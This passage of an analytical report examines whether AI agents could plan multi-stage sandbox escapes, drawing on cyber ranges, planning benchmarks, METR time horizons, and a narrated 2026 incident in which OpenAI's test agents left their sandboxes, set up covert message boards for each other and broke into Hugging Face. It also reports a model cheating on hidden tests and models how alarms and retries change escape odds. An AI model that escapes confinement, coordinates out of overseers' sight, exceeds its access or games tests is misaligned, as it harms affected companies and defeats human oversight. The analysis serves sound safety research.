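The early ranges could not show whether a model would cope with a properly secured network, so AISI built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did.

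GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

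A mistake in the network's configuration made the test easier than intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the machines at its edge. They still had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers them to have effectively started with a foothold. The next version will test entry from outside and movement within the network separately. Zero Energy was also small, had no real users or cloud services, and was missing security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not which requests the public versions will refuse.

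Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed, or whether they would have kept their access if someone had tried to remove them. For this reason, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators add active defenders.

GPT-5.6 Sol was released in July 2026, and by November it was behind the frontier. On Zero Energy, it never succeeded, while the newer model always did. AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompts. Other tests show a more gradual improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A single range can make a small difference in ability look very large if success depends on one or two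 hard steps.

In December, AISI published results from three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, performed about equally well, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi finished one of the ranges in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 finished it in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed Zero Energy.

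Tests by other groups found that defences still stopped most models in mid-2026. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, gave 18 models a defended company network to attack, and only Claude Mythos took control of it, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The models had no supporting software, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing a model in isolation understates the risk. The firm has since revised some of its rankings after testing newer models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges with defences on individual machines, reports that agents could get around some of those defences but struggled with long sequences after the first break-in. Their results varied a lot from run to run, and they left warning signs that a defender could have noticed. It was published in June, before the Astra models, so its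 results are out of date for the most capable models but may still describe weaker ones fairly well.

### How a range differs from an escape

The ranges most resemble the later part of a multi-stage escape, after an agent has left its sandbox for an unfamiliar network. The agent has to find out what is there, collect login details, move from one machine to the next and keep track of what it has learned. A model that can do this on The Last Ones could probably do it on a badly defended network around a sandbox.

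The ranges provide much less evidence about whether a model can get out of a sandbox in the first place. On The Last Ones, an agent can contact the network from the start, whereas an agent in a well-built sandbox may first have to break through a container or virtual machine. SandboxEscapeBench tests that step but gives the agent almost nothing to do afterward. A model that is good at breaking out may not be good at attacking a network, or vice versa, and high scores on both tests wouldn't show whether it could do the two in succession. Like the container tests, the ranges measure capability, not propensity, because AISI tells the agent to attack.

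A real sandbox might contain no usable weakness, whereas the early ranges always had one. Zero Energy is more realistic in this respect, because its designers did not know of a way through. However, the models tested on it could work for many hours without anyone stopping them. A developer who limits the length of a run or watches for unusual traffic would give an escaping agent far fewer chances to recover from mistakes.

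In another way, a range is the stricter test. An agent must get through all 32 steps to complete The Last Ones, but an escape may need only three or four, depending on the sandbox. A model that averages ten steps has already shown that it can build on its own results for that long. Whether it could escape would then depend mainly on how hard each stage was, and the early steps of the range are comparatively easy.

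A step count doesn't show whether the agent planned its route or searched for it. On Zero Energy, AISI saw models test one hypothesis after another, which looks more like a well-organised search than a plan made in advance.

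## How well do language models plan?

In 2023, the best language models failed at puzzles that a simple program can solve almost instantly. By early 2026, one model was solving more planning problems than programs that had won international planning competitions, and another had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. A lack of planning ability is therefore no longer an obvious reason to rule out a multi-stage escape. But the puzzles come with a complete list of possible actions and the software tasks come with clear instructions, whereas an agent in a sandbox has to discover what it can do before it can plan an escape.

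### What counts as a plan

Researchers in automated planning, a long-established field of AI, define a problem by its states, actions and goal. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can be taken and effects that change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that begins from the starting state. It is valid if each action's conditions hold when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal, so a computer can check it without human judgment.

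Stacking blocks is the classic example. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each move takes one block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another block with nothing on top. The shortest plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A checker would reject any plan that starts by moving A, because C is on top of it.

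Moving B onto C first is allowed and achieves half the goal, but it buries A under two blocks, so the planner has to undo the move later. A planner that looks ahead avoids this mistake, while one that searches by trial and error makes the move, gets stuck and backs up. Both can solve the puzzle because every move can be reversed.

Classical planning assumes that the planner sees the whole state and knows every action, and that each action has its stated effect, but any of these assumptions may fail in a sandbox.

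### The early failures

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench, the test at the centre of the early dispute. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they reported that GPT-4, the best model they tried, produced valid plans only about 12% of the time on average. PlanBench's block puzzles have at most five blocks, which can form only 501 arrangements, so a conventional program can check them all almost instantly.

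When the researchers disguised the same puzzles by renaming the actions and objects, GPT-4 solved almost none. Kambhampati's group concluded that models matched patterns from their training data and could not plan by themselves, though they could suggest ideas for a conventional planner to check. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes supporting work by Stechly and colleagues, who found that models struggled to correct their own plans and gained little from reasoning step by step.

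Results improved in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers). Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved about 98% of PlanBench's ordinary block puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. It still failed most puzzles that needed 20 or more moves.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and the replies

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple revived the dispute in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on puzzles up to a certain size and failed completely on larger ones. Near that size they began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Telling them the method for the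 Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Alex Lawsen replied that the test had mistaken a limit on answer length for a failure to plan. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk, from 1,023 moves for 10 disks to 32,767 for 15, and the models had to write out every move within a limited answer. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, they wrote correct ones.

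Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which take only 255 moves, even when they could work in stages. The length of the answer therefore explains only part of Apple's result.

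### Models against planning programs

The strongest evidence that models can now plan comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The block puzzles had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three planning programs, two of which had won tracks of the competition.

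They also made a version of every problem with random strings in place of all the meaningful names. A planning program does not use the meanings of names, so its score stays the same.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with meaningless names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
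| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. The programs ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per problem, whereas the models needed vastly more computing power. That difference matters when choosing a planner for practical use, but much less when judging what a model can do. An agent with a command line can also write a search program to do the planning, which this test did not allow.

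The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times. They did worse in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

### Reasoning and recall

Meaningless names should ruin the score of a model that only recalls solutions it has seen, but make no difference to one that only reasons from the rules. Every model that could solve the ordinary problems did worse when the names were meaningless. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%, GPT-5 lost 26% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%. Recall seems to matter less in the strongest of these three models and much more in the weakest.

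Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure alone. It might then have drawn on what it remembered about them. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains when they were disguised, the same drop as in the four it never recognised.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, maintained its performance in only some domains when meaningless names replaced the original ones in the problems. Its score fell from 19 to 3 on block puzzles and from 10 to zero on Sokoban. Of the 93 problems it still solved, 62 came from two of the more repetitive domains.

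A model that depends on recall may still be dangerous in a sandbox. Most sandboxes run ordinary software, whose names and commands are common in the model's training data. The score with ordinary names is therefore probably a better guide there than the score with meaningless names, which is more relevant to a barrier built from scratch.

### What small models find hard

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller open-weight models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Their 1,040 questions each covered one part of planning, such as which actions are possible now, what an action will change, or whether a situation can ever be reached, and none asked for a whole plan.

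A statistical analysis of the answers suggested two separate abilities. The first, working out the next step and its result, improved with larger models and with step-by-step reasoning. The second barely improved with either. It is the ability to judge the problem as a whole: whether a goal is reachable, and which intermediate situations every route to it must pass through. Being good at one ability did not make up for being bad at the other.

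The researchers then let the models work as agents that kept files of visited places and dead ends. Seven of the eight models with a working agent set-up did no better overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Such a model might choose sensible moves inside a sandbox and still use up its whole token budget on a dead end. But none of the models was near the frontier, so the study doesn't show whether larger ones have the same weakness.

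### Making a plan and carrying it out

A model may know the right plan and still make a mistake on step 40. Sinha, Arun and colleagues isolated this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models the plan and all the necessary facts, so that they only had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. Small models performed single steps almost perfectly but lost track of the total much sooner than large ones.

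Their accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because the record grew longer and partly because a model was more likely to make an error if the record already contained the model's own errors. Larger models had the second problem too, but reasoning models largely avoided it. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go, compared with about 430 for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described the same pattern in practical work, where agents often had more trouble linking many actions than performing any one of them. How quickly small errors add up depends on the number of stages and on whether the agent can recover from them.

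### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tests combine planning with execution. An agent gets a software task, a computer and a large token budget, and it has to produce something that works. METR summarises the results as a time horizon, as AISI does for cyber tasks. METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. **Collect tasks.** The suite in use for most of 2026 has 228 of them, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. They range from a few seconds of work to more than 20 hours, and software can score them automatically.
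2. **Time people.** Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate.
3. **Run the agent.** The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the model's chance of success for tasks of each human length.

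The formula for the curve, in the notation of a March note in which METR (2026) examined its own statistics, comes to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and h and β are numbers fitted to each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h divided by 4^(1/β).

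For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at roughly 70 minutes and the 90% horizon at about 18 minutes. The 12-hour figure is therefore of little use to an operator who needs a reliable model, but it matters to one who is worried about an escape, because an attacker that can try repeatedly can use a method that works half the time.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular 12-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's container escapes followed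 a similar pattern, with reliable success on some weaknesses and none on others.

### The figures and their limits

GPT-4, from 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values for three later models, from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
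| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% horizon more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. The intervals are wide, so the gap between the two increases may be partly noise.

The intervals are wide because the suite has too few difficult tasks. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had already said of the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, "I don't take the specific number literally".

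The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled. The formula has a single slope, so a few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut the 50% horizon to about seven hours.

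The growth rate is more certain. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 4.3 months since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

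Task difficulty for models doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily again beyond 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved far less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. For older models such as GPT-4o, with a horizon of about six minutes, the exact figure means little. METR also focuses on notable releases, so it has directly measured few small ones.

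METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

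### Successes that came from cheating

An agent can also pass a long task by cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

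METR said that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts at reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. METR's reviewers look for reward hacking and correct the scores, but any cases they miss go uncorrected.

Cheating makes a time horizon a worse measure of software skill, but it is more worrying evidence about escapes than an honest pass would be. The model found a loophole in its environment, worked out how to exploit it and did so without anyone suggesting the idea. Models did much the same in SandboxEscapeBench when they found unintended routes out of the containers.

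### Benchmarks and real work

Models do less well on the work AI companies give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its agents perform inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

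In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons are badly misleading for this reason. By Naam's calculation, the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply are 33 times as long as those seen in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The benchmark horizons are themselves extrapolated from a general index of model ability. The human times also aren't directly comparable, because METR's come from contractors who are new to the task, while a company's employees know their own code and finish sooner. A large gap would probably remain after correcting for both problems.

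Judgment seems to be a large part of planning. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models came close, and Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, in which none of six models met the standard expected of an employee.

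### From puzzles and software to sandboxes

A planning puzzle includes all the information needed to solve it, so a high score shows that a model can handle a long chain of dependent steps once it knows which steps are possible. In a sandbox, most of the work is finding out which steps are possible. I expect puzzle scores to predict failure better than success, because a model that can't keep track of a 20-step plan when it has all the rules is unlikely to do so when most of them are hidden.

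METR's tasks are closer to a real sandbox escape. A typical long task involves debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem, and an agent exploring an unfamiliar network has to work in much the same way. But METR writes its tasks to be clear and self-contained, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. The Zero Energy range is better evidence about discovery, because both Astra models had to find their own route.

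Poor judgment may hold back an escape less than it holds back research. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The end of an escape is also easy to check, since an agent can test whether it has reached an outside server. Feedback along the way is much poorer, because the agent gets no signal of whether a promising lead is worth another hour or whether its last command set off an alarm.

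Some mistakes in a sandbox can't be undone, as in Sokoban. A crash like those that ended Mythos Preview's failed escapes is one example. Trial and error works best when a wrong move only wastes time, as in the block puzzle.

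## How does the chance of success change with the number of stages?

If an agent has to get many steps right in a row, even a small chance of error at each step makes overall success unlikely. This is the simplest reason to expect a moderately capable model to fail at a long escape. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three assumptions: the agent never repairs a mistake, all the steps are about equally hard, and the agent gets only one attempt. Changing any of them can greatly change the estimated chance of success.

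### The compounding argument

Suppose an escape has n steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, whatever happened at the others. If a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing the whole escape is p^n:

| Chance of success per step (p) | 3 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.0008 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
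| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right will usually complete a three-step escape, but it will complete a sequence as long as The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, less than a fifth of the time. To have even odds of completing 32 steps, it needs to get about 97.9% of steps right.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen probability s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, this is about 13 steps when p is 0.95 and 69 when p is 0.99, so a gain of four percentage points per step makes the feasible sequence about five times as long. Two models that perform almost equally on single steps can therefore differ greatly on long sequences, and a slightly better successor can remove most of the protection provided by requiring many steps.

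### Ord's half-life model

At the University of Oxford, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T50)

where T50 is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that tasks might consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole.

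The half-life model also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Other AI models fit the prediction less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that are a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.6 (70 minutes and 12 hours) the ratio is only about a tenth. Success falls more gradually with task length than the half-life model predicts, so agents fail more short tasks and complete more long ones.

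In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the time scale. When k is 1, this is the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the curve falls more slowly at long lengths. k was below 1 for every AI model and around 0.6 for most. At 0.6, an agent has about a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under the half-life model. The half-life model therefore underestimated the chance that an agent could complete a long escape.

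Ord took the new curve to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of 32-step escape, and the agent's chance of success stays at 0.99 for every step of one and 0.91 for every step of the other. The average chance per step is still 0.95, but the chances of finishing are 0.72 and 0.05, which average 0.39, twice what the simple formula gives.

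Zhao also found that a step can become harder when it belongs to a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got every step right in a chain of 24 simple calculations in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a chain of 48, it got them all right in only 573. A larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The models did arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents, but it is a reason not to treat the product of success rates from short, separate tests as the chance that a long escape would succeed.

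### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Agents repair many of their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop software. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. Among three models compared on desktop tasks where all of them made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%.

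The chance of success falls much more slowly with the number of steps if the agent can repair some of its mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but repairs half of those mistakes, only 2.5% of steps end in lasting failure, and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 0.19 to 0.44. If it repairs 57% of its mistakes, the chance is about 0.5.

Repairing only some errors seems to help little, however. Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18% of those on which they repaired only some, and 21% of those on which they repaired none. These figures don't show how much repair itself helps, because hard tasks probably cause both unrepaired errors and failure. But they fit the idea that one unrepaired error is often enough to make a task fail.

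How much repair helps also depends on how quickly an error becomes permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. An agent has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step, and once it has gone wrong, each further step has a 5% chance of making the failure irreversible. Without recovery, the agent has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, that rises to about 60%. A model's ability to recover can therefore matter as much as its error rate.

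Agents are much worse at repairing errors that produce no visible sign than visible ones. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six models on computer workflows of more than 60 steps, where most failures came from bad decisions rather than slips such as clicking the wrong button. Without a hint, the models noticed only 20% to 38% of these hidden mistakes, after an average of 9 to 42 steps. *ASIWorld* (2026) reports that most agents in a simulated survival world eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled with multi-stage work when no error message prompted them.

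Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

A failed command in a sandbox usually returns a message, which the agent can use to try something else. But if the agent is wrong about what it has gained access to, it may see no message until many steps later. This is a particular problem for models that often report false successes, such as DeepSeek-R1, because an agent has no reason to repair a step it thinks has worked.

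### A few hard steps

The number of steps matters less when one of them is much harder than the rest. An agent with a 0.95 chance at each of 32 steps has a 0.19 chance of completing them all. A second agent, with a 0.99 chance at each of 31 steps and a 0.26 chance at the other, has the same overall chance. Ten more easy steps would lower the second agent's overall chance only to 0.17, whereas raising its chance at the hard step to 0.80 would increase it to 0.59. A three-stage escape through a strong virtual machine may therefore be far less likely to succeed than a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network.

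AISI's results on The Last Ones allow a rough check. If all 32 steps had been equally hard and the first failure had ended each attempt, Claude Mythos Preview's 3 complete runs out of 10 would put p at the 32nd root of 0.3, or about 0.963. The average number of steps completed would then be

p + p^2 + … + p^32 ≈ 18

The observed average was 22. The formula also predicts that the failed attempts would average about 12 steps, but they averaged about 18. This could mean that Mythos Preview recovered from early mistakes or that the hardest steps came late. But even if the formula were right, an average over ten attempts would often differ from its prediction by four steps, so this is weak evidence against it.

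Claude Opus 4.6's results are also consistent with a late obstacle. It averaged 16 steps, which under the simple model implies a complete run in about 22% of attempts, but it finished none of its ten attempts. Under that model, ten failures would happen by chance about 9% of the time. AISI's estimates of human effort also suggest that the end is harder.

### Repeated attempts

An agent that can retry is more likely to escape than one that gets a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.19, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is better than even after four attempts and about 0.88 (1 − 0.81^10) after ten.

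Attempts at the same task seem far from independent, though. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If each attempt at a task in the last group were a coin flip, a single attempt at a randomly chosen task would succeed half the time. With fully independent attempts, at least one success in ten tries would be almost certain. Here the chance would be only about two in three, because more tries wouldn't help with the tasks GPT-5 always failed.

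This is true of other models besides GPT-5. METR usually runs each model six times per task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and the outcome depended only on the model and the length of the task. Whether a model succeeds seems to depend heavily on the particular task and much less on luck.

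An agent with a 0.19 chance of escaping per attempt could therefore have anywhere from a 0.19 to a 0.88 chance of escaping at least once in ten tries. The lower figure applies if the agent always escapes from 19% of sandboxes and never from the others. The higher one applies if its chance is 0.19 in every sandbox and each attempt is independent. Repetition could be more useful than METR's repeated runs suggest, because METR starts every run afresh, whereas an agent that remembers its failures can try a different approach. A model run by many operators also encounters many sandboxes whose weaknesses may differ, so its chance of escaping from at least one can be high even if repeated attempts on any single sandbox are useless.

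### What a failed attempt costs

Repeated attempts require the agent to survive its failures. Suppose that the operators notice each failed attempt with probability d and then stop the agent for good, and that otherwise it tries again without limit. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, its chance of ever escaping is

s / (s + d(1 − s))

When s is 0.19 and the operators notice every failure, the agent has effectively one attempt and its chance of escaping stays at 0.19. The chance rises to 0.32 if they notice half of the failures and to 0.70 if they notice one in ten. These figures assume independent attempts, so they are too high for an agent that fails because it lacks a necessary skill.

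A crash can also end the attempt, as it did in all of Mythos Preview's failed container escapes. But if someone restarts the sandbox and gives the agent the same task again, as the researcher did in the virtual machine trial, a crash barely sets the agent back.

Retries within a single attempt also raise the chance of success. If an agent can try a step ten times without penalty, and the tries are independent, a 0.26 chance per try becomes a 0.95 chance of passing the step. The p in the compounding formula therefore depends partly on the sandbox. An alarm that stops the run after one suspicious failure can lower p without making any step harder.

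Alarms that react only to failures help least against short escapes. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, an agent completes three steps without a failure 86% of the time, and the alarm has nothing to detect.

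## Did the models that broke out in 2026 plan it?

The models planned their escapes only in part. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune (2026) described the attack as "a multistep plot of its own creation". Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning found that the agents had set goals, divided up work and prepared experiments hours ahead. But they describe no plan that led from the sandbox to Hugging Face. The agents got there through a series of discoveries, using each one to work out their next move. In most of the year's other incidents, the models had little need to plan because testers had left an internet connection open, on purpose or by mistake.

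### How isolation failed between May and July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a flag by exploiting the flaw in its one target program, and any other method counted as a failure under the instructions. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an OpenAI-hosted package service that could reach the internet.

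According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began two months earlier, in training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without the internet. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

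A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took the service offline. Security staff then found the intrusion, blocked the route to administrator access and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

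Within about a day, agents had found another way to the internet and were setting up new message boards. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container, and a second did so independently that night. Network controls then blocked the second agent from the internet, but it got past them through the package service. This is the clearest published case of a single agent getting through several barriers in a row.

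On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online. A day later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker, a process that handles datasets, to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 workers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. Along the way, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files in someone's account at another firm, which OpenAI does not name.

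Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to Scientific American, it knew that autonomous agents had attacked it but not which model they ran on. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. In late May, some of its staff had already seen an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. The agents had about eight weeks, with one interruption, between first reaching the internet and OpenAI shutting the test down.

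### What the independent investigators could see

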